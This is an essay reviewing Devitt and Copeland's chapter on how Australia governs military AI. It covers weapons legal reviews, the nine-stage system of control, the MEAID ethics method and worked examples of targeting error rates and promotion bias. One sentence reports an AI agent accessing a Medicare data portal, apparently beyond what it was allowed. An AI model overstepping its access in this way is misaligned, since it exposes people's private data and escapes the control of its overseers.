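# Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland on How Australia Governs AI in Defence

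## The chapter, its authors and its argument

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* is a book chapter by the philosopher Kate Devitt and the military lawyer Damian Copeland. They survey the laws, doctrines, ethics principles and technical methods relevant to military artificial intelligence (AI) in Australia around 2021. They conclude that the country had many parts of a system for governing military AI but no policy connecting them. "Defence" here means the Australian Department of Defence and the country's armed forces, the Australian Defence Force (ADF). Defence had no public AI policy when they wrote, and published its first in March 2026.

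Devitt and Copeland dated their first draft 21 November 2021 and marked it for peer review. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv that month and revised it in March 2022, and Routledge published it as chapter 10 of *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*. The original abstract ends with a description of "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" (MEAID), a technical report from the same year. In the revised abstract, they shifted the emphasis by adding a call for a policy framework, which is now the recommendation that most needs testing.

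### The authors

Devitt now works under the name S. Kate Conroy, according to *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). She has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT) says she was Chief Scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre, from 2020 to 2023, and led its work on ethics, law and assurance. CEVAST's undated profile, *Kate Devitt*, also describes her as a robotics ethics researcher for the Defence Science and Technology Group, Defence's research agency. Trusted Autonomous Systems and the Defence Science and Technology Group both contributed to MEAID.

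ABC News (2026) reported in May 2026 that she had started as the first general manager of the Australian AI Safety Institute, a new body in the federal industry department that will monitor and test AI systems and share information about their risks. The department gave her title at the time as general manager for AI governance, with a team that was still setting up the institute. *S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker page of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), now lists her as general manager of the AI Safety Institute. She is also still the Royal Australian Air Force's lead for responsible AI, as a reservist. ABC News noted that in a 2022 paper she warned that armed forces could turn their own people into "bad apples" by handing more wartime decisions to AI.

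Copeland came to the subject through legal reviews of new weapons. He joined the Army Legal Corps in 2006 and carried out these reviews for Defence while serving in Canberra, according to ANU's *Damian Copeland*. Around the time of the chapter, he was a military legal adviser and a part-time senior research fellow at the University of Queensland, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's contributor page, *Damian Copeland*. The podcast Law and the Future of War also introduced him as a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in such reviews. He has since retired from the Army as a colonel. In October 2025 he was teaching weapons review in Sanremo, and the course programme, IIHL's *Legal Review of New Tech Weapons*, lists his affiliation as Article 36 Legal. Brill published his book on reviewing autonomous weapons in 2024, and Asia-Pacific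 Institute for Law and Security's *Law and the Future of War* has a recording of its launch.

### The law of war and autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and binds both sides, whoever started the war. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, never civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to check the target, choose the weapon and timing that spare civilians most, and call off the attack if the facts change. Proportionality is probably the hardest of these rules for a machine to apply, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure and the right answer depends on what the commander knows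 and wants at the time.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is usually described as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have never agreed on a definition, and a broad one includes some old equipment, such as the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Lawyers are troubled that the person responsible for an attack makes the last decision before the weapon has found its target. Devitt and Copeland therefore adopt a position from the legal scholar Rain Liivoja and colleagues, that users must be reasonably confident of how such a weapon will behave before they deploy it.

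In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) saw whether anyone can use an AWS lawfully as a fundamental question behind the international debate. They regarded national legal reviews as a critical way to stop or restrict unlawful systems, but acknowledged that state practice was limited and that no standard method existed.

Governments hold that debate mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017. The GGE can discuss and recommend rules but cannot make law, and it works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Australia has told the GGE that existing law is enough for now.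 It made this case most fully in a 2019 paper on its "system of control", which describes nine stages in a weapon's life at which humans control it.

### The argument

Devitt and Copeland open with a flight by the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed Australian military aircraft, at Woomera in South Australia on 27 February 2021. It flew a pre-programmed route under remote supervision, and the Air Force announced an order for six. Following a pre-programmed route is far from selecting targets, and they write only that the flight "hinted at" full autonomy, using it as evidence of intent. The government had also named robotics, AI and autonomous systems a priority for Australian industry, hoping to speed up decisions, reduce operators' workload and put fewer people in danger. Their draft quotes Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then head of Air Force capability, who wanted ethical and legal questions settled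 "at the same pace that the technology is developed".

Devitt and Copeland next look for rules that could keep that pace. Australia's industry department had published eight AI ethics principles for civilian use in 2019: human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. They compare these principles with MEAID's headings and find that none corresponds to the heading on law. The principles therefore don't cover distinction or proportionality, or give guidance on when or how to use force.

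Contestability shows the difficulty best. Under this principle, people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely process for challenging its use or output. A sailor whom an algorithm passes over for promotion could use such a process, but a person whom an algorithm marks as a target could not. The civilian principles' silence on force proves little, because nobody wrote them to govern it. But Devitt and Copeland need to show only that Australia could not offer the eight principles as its military AI policy, and they seem to be right about that.

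Weapons law covers some military AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Devitt and Copeland rate this duty highly, but much military AI is neither a weapon nor a way of fighting. In the draft, they assign AI in new weapons to Defence Legal and AI for managing workplace health and safety to the Defence People Group, which handles personnel.

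Ordinary military doctrine, which Devitt and Copeland quote extensively, does not fully cover what is left, because it binds the officer who uses a system but not the company that designs it. The ADF's leadership doctrine makes every leader responsible for pursuing goals ethically and lawfully, without exception, and this includes commanders who rely on AI. But by the time an officer receives a system, the main design choices have already been made.

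The chapter's argument ends with procurement. Defence buys equipment through a four-phase process that runs from strategy and concepts to disposal, with a government decision between phases. Devitt and Copeland expect future military AI to depend more and more on civilian research, and so on developers outside Defence's chain of command. If Defence states its legal and ethical requirements early, those developers can build to them before they enter the process, so that problems don't surface in the middle of a purchase. Devitt and Copeland therefore want a policy that defines the requirements, draws on the defence industry's knowledge, and provides a practical method for finding and reducing legal and ethical risks throughout a project. They propose MEAID as the method.

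Most of the argument is coherent. The evidence is weakest at the end, because the case for a policy rests on gaps between documents. Devitt and Copeland don't describe any purchase that went wrong because there was no policy, and they don't estimate what the extra work would cost a small supplier. A sceptic could agree that every gap they identify exists and still prefer to close each one with a narrow instruction to the office concerned.

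### From targeting to promotions

The best answer to that sceptic is the classification of military AI that Devitt and Copeland reproduce from MEAID in Annex A. It has seven functions, four in warfighting and three in running the organisation that supports it.

| Function | Examples in Annex A |
|---|---|
| Force application | Autonomous weapons; estimating collateral damage; telling combatants from non-combatants |
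| Force protection | Close-in weapon systems; cyber network defence; autonomous decoys and medical evacuation |
| Force sustainment | Resupply vehicles; predicting casualty rates; medical AI in combat |
| Situational understanding | Recognising objects in video; monitoring social media; predicting what groups and individuals will do |
| Personnel | Recruitment; postings and promotion; discipline |
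| Enterprise logistics | Warehouse vehicles; predictive maintenance; forecasting fuel needs |
| Business process improvement | Record-keeping; policy chatbots; business planning |

No single rule fits all of these systems. If Defence required a human to approve every output before it took effect, a close-in gun would be useless because the missile would arrive first. The same rule might be too weak for a promotion algorithm, because a tired manager can approve a biased ranking as easily as a fair one. The authors are concerned about such bias. They cite Amazon, which withdrew an AI recruitment tool after finding it was biased against women, and suggest that Defence work with the Australian Human Rights Commission on its own personnel decisions.

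The awkward cases are tools that are neither weapons nor office software. Software that estimates collateral damage or predicts how a group of people will act doesn't fire anything, but a commander may rely on it when deciding whether an attack is proportionate. IHL governs that decision, but whether the software needs its own review as a "means or method of warfare" is much less clear than for a missile. Copeland's teaching suggests that the issue has become more prominent since 2021, as the IIHL course of October 2025 included a session on AI tools for command decisions alongside those on cyber and autonomous weapons. These tools are a stronger reason for an overall policy than the autonomous weapons that get most of the attention, because neither the civilian principles nor weapons review clearly covers them.

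Annex A is older than ChatGPT, and the chatbots it lists answer questions about policy. A general-purpose model today could do work in most of the seven rows. The authors sorted AI by what people use it for, which limits the damage to the scheme. Drafting a fuel forecast is still different from proposing a target, even when one model does both.

### What Australians thought

The chapter takes its evidence on public attitudes from two 2020 surveys. Neil Selwyn and Beatriz Gallo Cordoba surveyed more than 2,000 people and found Australians fairly well informed and positive about AI, and proud of their country's science. They also found worry about government use of automated decisions and linked this worry to the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used automated income averaging to claim unlawful debts from people on welfare. Steve Lockey, Nicole Gillespie and Caitlin Curtis surveyed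 more than 2,500 people and found that trust in AI systems was low, although most people accepted or tolerated them. Respondents most trusted research institutions and Defence organisations to use AI, and least trusted commercial organisations. They expected government to regulate AI.

Defence ranked first, but trust was generally low, so the result is only a limited endorsement. It is also in tension with the procurement argument, because if commercial firms design more of Defence's AI, the institution people trusted most will depend on the kind they trusted least. That gives Defence a reason to show the public what it asks of its suppliers.

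Public opinion of AI has not improved since. ABC News described a newer survey of 23 countries in which Australians used AI widely but tied for last in how positively they felt about it. Some 68 per cent worried about losing control over decisions AI made on their behalf, and 81 per cent supported stronger rules for organisations that use it. ABC News gave no separate figure for Defence, so it is unclear whether the 2020 ranking still holds. Demand for regulation has had some effect on the civilian side. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed AI safety mandates, and The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) carried academic comment on them. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* linked the government's plan for a regulator to an incident in which an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal.

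### Limits of the chapter

Devitt and Copeland worked from public documents. They say they cover 2018 to 2021, although the March 2022 revision added a few newer sources, some on the war in Ukraine. Their finding that Defence had no AI governance framework therefore applies only to what Defence had published, and internal or classified instructions may have existed. They also ask how far national strategies match the experience of the commanders and public servants who use AI, but they could not settle the question.

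Devitt was the lead author of MEAID, the method that the chapter recommends, and Copeland worked in a field that would grow if Defence took the advice. Two of the favourable opinions of MEAID that they cite come from people connected to the authors or the book. One is a post on the Red Cross committee's blog by Copeland himself and Lauren Sanders. The other is a 2021 study by Zoe Stanley-Lockman, whom the November draft lists as one of the book's editors. Devitt and Copeland name all these people openly, and people who build a method usually know it best. Still, their praise for MEAID should count as a description by its makers and colleagues until projects that have used it, or reviewers with no part in it, provide firmer evidence.

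## Legal review of weapons and the nine-stage system of control

The legal review of weapons is compulsory, unlike MEAID, which was only advice when Devitt and Copeland recommended it. Australia has relied heavily on the review in Geneva. In August 2018, Australia gave the GGE a working paper, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The paper on the system of control followed in 2019. Devitt and Copeland quote an ADF document that describes the two papers as "an attempt to demonstrate" that existing law is sufficient for current and envisaged weapons. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what reviewers can learn about a machine that picks its own targets, and on what Defence does with their findings.

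### How a review works

Article 36 applies when a state is studying or developing a weapon, as well as buying one, and requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Australia's Chief of the Defence Force has directed that modified weapons also be reviewed, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission to parliament, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024). Weapons lawyers in a Defence directorate conduct these reviews in one or more stages. They decide whether the item is a weapon, set out its normal use and technical details, and check it against the principles in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The main principles are that a weapon must be able to distinguish civilians from military targets and must not cause unnecessary suffering.

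Copeland described the usual order of the legal checks in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), when he was the ADF's director of operations and international law. Once reviewers establish that an item is a weapon, they check whether a treaty bans or restricts that type, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause superfluous injury or have indiscriminate effects. The state can then add its own limits as a matter of policy. Sanders and Copeland also place the Martens clause at this last step. Where no treaty rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience.

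All these checks concern the weapon's normal or expected use. A soldier can murder a prisoner with any rifle, but reviewers don't reject rifles for that reason, because they presume that soldiers will obey the law. They can't presume this of software. Sanders and Copeland compare a heavy machine gun that a soldier fires with the same gun in an autonomous self-defence role. Reviewers must ask how the autonomous gun would treat an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, which they need not ask about the soldier's gun. They must also examine distinction and precautions in detail, because no gunner is there to apply those rules.

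Defence's reviewers may already consider more than the weapon itself. *Defence FOI 187/20/21*, a partly redacted freedom-of-information release from the Australian Department of Defence, includes papers that cite treaty articles on proportionality as well as those on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. The citations alone don't show how reviewers applied these articles.

For autonomous weapons, Copeland proposes an additional "functional review". For each function that targeting law governs, such as telling a tank from a truck, reviewers identify the rules that apply, the standard the software must meet and where it will operate. They also decide how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. Testers then try the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, because a system can perform a task lawfully in one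 setting but not in another.

Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix. One line might cover the ability to tell a specific military target from a civilian object, with entries for the data the system needs and for the effects of light, smoke, distance and terrain. They take their sequence of tests from earlier work by Copeland and Luke Reynolds, in which engineers start with the code, move to simulation and finish with physical trials. This order reveals weaknesses while engineers can still fix them.

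A review normally ends with advice that the weapon is unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the Australian Government undertook not to deploy any capability that it cannot use lawfully. But an autonomous weapon is more likely to receive restrictions, because its performance will vary from task to task. Sanders and Copeland imagine a drone that can identify a target well enough from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres through smoke. The state could limit the drone to those distances, send the software back for more development, forbid the task, or have programmers build in a human decision at that point.

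### The nine stages

A restriction in a legal memo works only if someone carries it through training, planning and orders. The system of control is Australia's account of how that happens. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), Australia told the GGE that the system "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage of design, development, training and use. Devitt and Copeland list the stages by name only. Sanders explains several of them in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, and the rest can be read in their ordinary military sense.

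| Stage | What it controls |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | What the government wants the military to acquire, and the law and policy that limit its use |
| 2. Design and development | What engineers build the weapon to do, and the limits they build into it |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Whether the weapon performs as intended and whether its use would be lawful |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Whether the weapon enters service, and who may operate it |
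| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Which weapons a force takes on a particular operation |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Limits for that operation, such as area, duration and types of target |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Whether the unit and its equipment are ready for the mission |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Who may order an attack, and under what rules of engagement and targeting directives |
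| 9. After-action evaluation | What happened, and what people at the other stages should change |

Sanders illustrates the idea with a soldier firing a rifle. By the time the soldier pulls the trigger, the government has chosen to buy that rifle, testers have checked its performance, lawyers have reviewed it, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and commanders have set rules on when to fire. Much of the human control over the shot comes before the soldier fires. On this view, a person need not exercise control at the moment of attack. With the right design and limits on deployment, an autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out a lethal strike even if nobody intervened after the decision to deploy it.

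This is less radical than it sounds, since nobody steers an ordinary artillery shell after it is fired. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while an aircraft might search for targets for hours, so more can change before it strikes. The commander's decision did not take account of a bus that arrives in the second hour. The claim therefore holds only if the limits set in advance keep the weapon within circumstances that a person has considered. Sanders recognises this for proportionality, which depends on the circumstances at the time of the strike, and says that programmers or commanders may have to bar a weapon in advance from any strike where it cannot assess those circumstances.

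The Australian Human Rights Commission agrees that controls should apply throughout a weapon's life, but wants a significant share of them at the point of use. It recommended that the armed forces always keep an "informed human in the loop" when using autonomous weapons, meaning someone who actively scrutinises the system's output and knows about biases such as the tendency to trust machines too much. This is a reasonable requirement for an aircraft that hunts vehicles, but a warship's close-in guns could not meet it.

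### A hypothetical aircraft

Suppose Defence wants to buy an armed uncrewed aircraft whose software classifies vehicles as military or civilian and attacks the military ones. In this hypothetical case, the classifier is wrong about 2 per cent of vehicles in desert tests and 9 per cent in urban tests. Lawyers approved the aircraft's missile years ago and no treaty bans the aircraft, so the outcome of the review depends on the classifier.

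Reviewers would want to know how many tests produced those figures. One error in 50 trials is 2 per cent, but the true error rate could still be about 10 per cent. A hundred errors in 5,000 trials would put the true rate close to 2 per cent. Reviewers would also ask how often the classifier makes each kind of error, because mistaking a taxi for a tank may kill the people in it, while the opposite mistake wastes an opportunity to attack. For simplicity, we can assume that it makes both mistakes at the same rate.

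The mix of vehicles on the ground matters even more. Suppose half of 1,000 vehicles in the desert are military. The software correctly marks 490 of them for attack and wrongly marks 10 civilian vehicles, so 2 per cent of the marked vehicles are civilian. Now suppose only 20 of 1,000 vehicles in the city are military. The software marks about 18 of those and about 88 civilian vehicles, so more than four in five of the marked vehicles are civilian. The error rate in the city is four and a half times the desert rate, but the civilian share of marked vehicles is about forty times as high. Even if the error rate in the city fell to 2 per cent, half the marked vehicles would still be civilian.

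A sensible review would find the aircraft lawful with restrictions. It could attack autonomously in open desert, against the types of vehicle used in the tests and in light and weather similar to those in the tests. Over built-up areas it could search and track, but a person would have to identify each target from evidence other than the software's label and authorise the attack. An operator who sees only the label has little basis for rejecting it.

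The later stages would put the restriction into effect. Defence could refuse to accept the aircraft into service until the manufacturer had added a lock that disables autonomous attack over towns, and could teach operators why the lock was there. Planners of an urban operation would leave the aircraft behind or use it only for scouting. For a desert operation, they would set a permitted area and a time limit, and technicians would confirm before departure that the aircraft carried the software version testers had approved. The rules of engagement would repeat the ban on autonomous urban attacks, and the commander would still have to judge proportionality. After each mission, analysts would compare the strikes with the test results. If 6 per cent of the targets in the desert turned out to be civilian, the lawyers would have to reopen the review.

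Awkward cases remain, because deserts contain villages and refugees may drive through the permitted area. The enemy will also adapt. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that friendly sensors no longer recognise them as military. Countering such tricks might require software updates within hours. But the 2 per cent figure would describe only the old classifier, and nobody could repeat the desert trials that quickly. Sanders and Copeland would let lawyers in the field assess small changes and refer larger ones, such as the introduction of machine learning, to the strategic level of government. Under that scheme, someone must decide before the war whether retraining a classifier counts as a small change or a large one.

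The reviewers also cannot look up whether 2 per cent is good enough, because IHL sets no acceptable error rate. Sanders and Copeland point to the *Galić* case, in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. They add that a state may hold a machine to a higher standard for ethical reasons. The state must decide how many wrong vehicles in a hundred are compatible with a reasonable belief. The answer could depend on the alternatives. If a remote operator could check every target at no risk, even 2 per cent would be hard to defend, because the rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. An error rate of 9 per cent would be easier to defend if human crews over the same city made more mistakes than the software.

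Commanders need these details as much as the lawyers do. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviews should also help inform commanders how to use AI lawfully on the battlefield. For the hypothetical aircraft, a certificate marked "lawful with restrictions" would be much less useful to a commander than the two error rates and the conditions they depend on.

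### Sanders's assessment

Sanders's main concern about the system of control is also that Australia identified the points where people exercise control, but not the standard a machine must meet at each one. She reports that government, academic and industry participants at a University of Queensland conference largely agreed. They wanted Australia to specify the standards, explain how checks at different stages fit together, and decide which legal judgements it will never delegate to a machine.

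Sanders describes two strengths of the system that are also weaknesses. First, the system mostly restates how a modern military already buys weapons and controls force, so it costs little and the people who must apply it understand it. For the same reason, Defence could adopt it superficially and devote no resources to the problems peculiar to autonomy. Second, checks throughout a weapon's life can account for more of what affects its behaviour, but they also spread responsibility. Suppose the hypothetical aircraft destroyed a taxi near a desert village after the testers had reported their figures honestly, the lawyers had written a restriction, the planners had drawn the permitted area and the operator had stayed inside it. They could each say that they had done their job. Sanders therefore wants responsibilities clearly divided, so that nobody treats legality as "someone else's problem".

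She still calls the system "a useful scaffold" to which Australia can now add legal standards. That seems fair, and she is a former Army legal officer who has written with Copeland, not a hostile critic. But the system is weak support for Australia's claim in Geneva that existing law is enough. If the state must still decide what counts as compliance, the list of stages shows where Australia could apply the law, but little about how strictly it would. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) also covers the life cycle from research to decommissioning, and applies to all of Defence's AI.

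### The parliamentary inquiry

An Australian parliamentary subcommittee heard arguments about Article 36 in 2024, during an inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report. The resulting report's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records Defence's position that legal reviews and layered controls cover autonomous weapons and AI.

The Australian Human Rights Commission called the reviews a critical safeguard but objected that they lack transparency and accountability, because states are trusted to conduct them in good faith, need not disclose the outcome, and face no mechanism to enforce compliance. It added, citing a British House of Lords inquiry, that few states have the capacity to do reviews, that no binding guidance explains how to do them, and that a review can quickly become inaccurate if the weapon learns from new data.

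It also said that AI could arguably never comply with the proportionality rule, because it cannot understand the value of human life. This objection is weaker because it assumes that the machine must make the proportionality judgement. Under the system of control, a commander could make that judgement in advance, or bar the weapon from attacks that require a new one.

Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland took the opposite view of the law. He told the inquiry that the existing rules can in principle deal with new technologies, although many may need fresh interpretation. He conceded that criminal responsibility poses a difficulty, because courts often look for a person who acted with intent and knowledge, and there may be no such person when a system acts autonomously. Even then, he said, the state that chose to use the system is responsible.

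The subcommittee agreed with Liivoja on both points. It also told Defence to develop ways of testing these systems before they enter service, to design them to reduce automation bias, and to train people in the systems' limits. Devitt and Copeland quote an earlier, less confident Senate committee, which in 2015 was "not convinced" that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons.

Liivoja has the better case on the content of the rules. But the commission's strongest objection was about whether anyone outside government can tell if a state follows them, and a rule can be adequate even if nobody checks compliance. In its concluding comments, the subcommittee urged Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 obligations but did not address the secrecy of reviews. Liivoja's own research group was less satisfied with Defence than his evidence on the law might suggest. It called Defence's AI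 policy "confused and convoluted" and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it.

States could make reviews more open without changing the law on weapons. The British organisation Article 36, named after the provision, worked with a Harvard Law School clinic on lessons from other kinds of regulation. They suggested publishing some results, giving independent bodies a role in enforcement, reviewing a weapon again when new evidence of harm appears, and making someone politically accountable for the outcome.

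### The expert meetings

Australia has preferred voluntary exchange of information, and has convened three expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons, in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Copeland chaired the 2024 meeting, which drew government and outside experts from eight countries: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that officials explained their national practices and then discussed topics such as common definitions, security and the role of industry. They hope that sharing this information will build confidence between states, but admit that legal review "remains far from universal". The eight countries did not include China or Russia, so for now the exchange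 mostly builds confidence among countries that already largely trust each other.

The Geneva meeting added presentations on work by the Red Cross committee, civil society and academics to support national reviews, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Australia has also contributed to the Legal Reviews Portal, a United Nations website where states can exchange information about their review processes.

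The experts who lead this work are few and closely connected. The University of Queensland lists a 2022 journal article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders on how useful weapons reviews are in addressing concerns about autonomous weapons. So the officer who chaired the 2024 meeting, the academic who defended existing law before parliament and the person who wrote the most careful critique of the system of control are co-authors. They know the subject well, but outside scrutiny would have to come from other people.

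Copeland's functional review has at least moved beyond academic writing. In a Lieber Institute post of March 2024, he reported that the ADF had revised its internal guide to legal reviews and added a part on new technology, including autonomous weapons. He expected Defence to trial the functional step over the following 12 to 24 months, so the trial would have ended by March 2026.

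## From an ethics method to a Defence policy

Australia's weapons reviews don't cover software such as a program that recommends sailors for promotion. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (MEAID) was meant to cover all of Defence's AI projects, whether or not the product is a weapon. It grew out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. According to its catalogue entry, 104 people attended from 45 organisations, including Defence, other government agencies, universities, civil society and defence companies. Australian Defence Magazine listed the 20 topics that emerged, including supply chains, explainability, surrender and de-escalation.

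Defence released *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, by Devitt, Gan and colleagues, on 16 February 2021 but did not present it as policy. The report states at the front that it describes a workshop and does not give Defence's official position. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) described the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy and doctrine. iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* noted that Defence was still reviewing the checklist, one of the report's three tools.

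### The five facets

The MEAID authors sorted the workshop's topics into five facets and wrote a question for each, where most ethics frameworks have principles.

The question for responsibility is "who is responsible for AI?" Commanders must understand a system well enough to foresee what it may do, but so many people contribute to a decision that it can be hard to identify one who is responsible for it. Devitt and Copeland warn of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

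Governance concerns how people control the AI. Designers have to decide where in the system that control happens, and guard against operators trusting the AI too much or too little. One suggested safeguard is to show operators how uncertain the AI is about the options it offers.

The topic of trust covers how people can come to trust an AI system. MEAID divides trust into competence and integrity, and integrity into motives, honesty and character. These last three are a poor fit for software, but it is reasonable to want to know about them in the company selling it. Devitt and Copeland also distinguish trust from reliance. Soldiers planning countermeasures may rely on an enemy drone's regular flight path without trusting the drone.

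The law facet covers lawful use, including under IHL and the rules of engagement. Programmers can build a legal rule into software only if the rule is clear enough to encode, and lawmakers sometimes leave rules vague on purpose. For traceability, Defence should keep the training data, assumptions, test results and decisions on record so that investigators can "rewind" a decision that went badly. Decisions that turn out well may escape this scrutiny, as Devitt and Copeland point out, so a poor process can continue as long as it happens to produce good results.

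Questions suit military AI because its uses vary widely, and the answer for a close-in gun can differ from the answer for a payroll system. But a project team can give weak answers to all five questions and still complete the exercise.

### What civilian principles leave out

In the comparison in Annex B of the chapter, Devitt and Copeland found no civilian principle to match the law facet. The comparison also includes the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's nearest match for law is a general commitment to the rule of law, which gives no guidance on whom a force may attack. Neither the Australian nor the OECD principles have an equivalent for traceability, although Devitt and Copeland consider it implied.

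The gap on law is the serious one, because an engineer who follows all eight Australian principles has no reason to train a system to recognise a white flag as a sign of surrender. The system could be reliable, secure, private and transparent and still attack a surrendering soldier. The workshop's list of topics included "protected symbols and surrender".

The rest of the comparison in Annex B is less precise. Devitt and Copeland put the civilian principle of accountability under governance, although it fits the question about responsibility at least as well. The comparison is good evidence that the civilian principles are missing something, but it is a less useful guide to where each principle belongs.

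### The three tools

The simplest tool is a checklist. A project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with its operators, how someone might misuse it, and which ethical framework applies. The team also brings in subject experts and checks that the system works as intended.

The Ethical AI Risk Matrix turns concerns into tasks. Each row lists an activity, the facet and topic it addresses, the risk to the project if nobody acts, specific actions, a timeline, outcomes, the people responsible and the current status. Engineers already keep similar documents for technical risks, so the format is easy to adopt.

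For larger and riskier programs, contractors would write a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). MEAID includes a data item description for it, a standard form that sets out what the document must contain. Defence would then have a written plan to hold the contractor to. A project needs a LEAPP only if its ethical risk is above a threshold, which Devitt and Copeland don't give in the chapter. A supplier that rates its own project has a reason to rate its risk low, so Defence would need to check the rating.

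### One row for a promotion algorithm

Suppose Defence is developing an AI to help Navy promotion boards. The AI learns from past promotions. In a test on old records, it recommends 100 of 1,000 eligible sailors, of whom 800 are men and 200 are women. It picks 88 men (11 per cent) and 12 women (6 per cent), when equal rates would have put 20 women on the list. Chance alone would produce so few women about one time in 40. Inspecting the model shows that it gives great weight to unbroken sea service, which parental leave interrupts.

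One row of the matrix might then read as follows, turned on its side to fit the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Compare recommendation rates for men and women, with and without career breaks |
| Facet and topic | Trust: data subjects |
| Risk to project objectives if nobody acts | High: boards receive a list that undervalues qualified women, and Defence may have to withdraw the tool |
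| Specific actions | Retrain without unbroken service as an input; repeat the test; have a board rank a sample of sailors without seeing the AI's list |
| Timeline | Before any real board uses the tool, then every year |
| Outcomes | A written result, and a decision to proceed, change the tool or stop |
| Responsible party | A named officer in the Defence People Group |
| Status | Open: the first test showed a gap |

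The row is useful because it gives a named officer a task and a deadline. Someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and whether sea service matters enough to the job for the Navy to keep counting it. Dropping sea service may not be enough, because the number of postings a sailor has held could provide much the same information.

In the risk field, as the chapter describes it, the team estimates the risk to the project's objectives rather than to the people affected. If the objective is to save board members' time, a biased list still meets it. For a tool like this one, the team would have to make fairness an objective before unfairness could count as a serious risk in the matrix.

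### Before the purchase begins

Defence's procurement cycle runs through strategy and concepts, risk mitigation and requirement setting, acquisition, and service and disposal. Devitt and Copeland's argument suggests an order for using the tools, though they don't assign each one to a phase. Defence would publish its legal and ethical requirements before the cycle begins. Teams would use the checklist and start the matrix during the first two phases. The LEAPP would be ready when the government decides whether to buy, alongside the Article 36 review if the system is a weapon. Teams would keep updating the matrix while the system is in service.

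If the supplier of the promotion algorithm knows in advance that Defence will require results for men and women, it can keep the data needed to calculate them. A supplier that learns this during the purchase may have to collect the data again and retrain the model while Defence waits. Devitt and Copeland expect early notice to help companies direct their development money better and Defence buy faster. But a company would have to pay for the extra work before it had a contract, and might never get one.

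### Who has used MEAID

Devitt and Copeland write that industry has adopted MEAID, and cite the website of one company, Athena AI. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), which reuses MEAID's title, presents a case study of that company's system, built in an industry-led project with government funding. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and Devitt and her MEAID co-author Jason Scholz also co-wrote the paper.

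The chapter also cites a 2021 case study that Devitt co-wrote about a system called Allied Impact. This appears to be the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study*, a collaboration between Defence, the prime minister's department and the Australian National University. The researchers applied MEAID to an "envisioned" tactical command system, so they could test how well the method raises ethical concerns but not whether acting on those concerns would improve a finished product. Australia was also trialling MEAID in an AI project with its allies, according to Zoe Stanley-Lockman's 2021 study.

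So people did use the method, which is not true of most ethics frameworks. But its developers took part in both case studies, and neither study was written by an outside team that used MEAID on an ordinary purchase and reported what it cost or what problems it prevented.

### The 2026 Policy Settings

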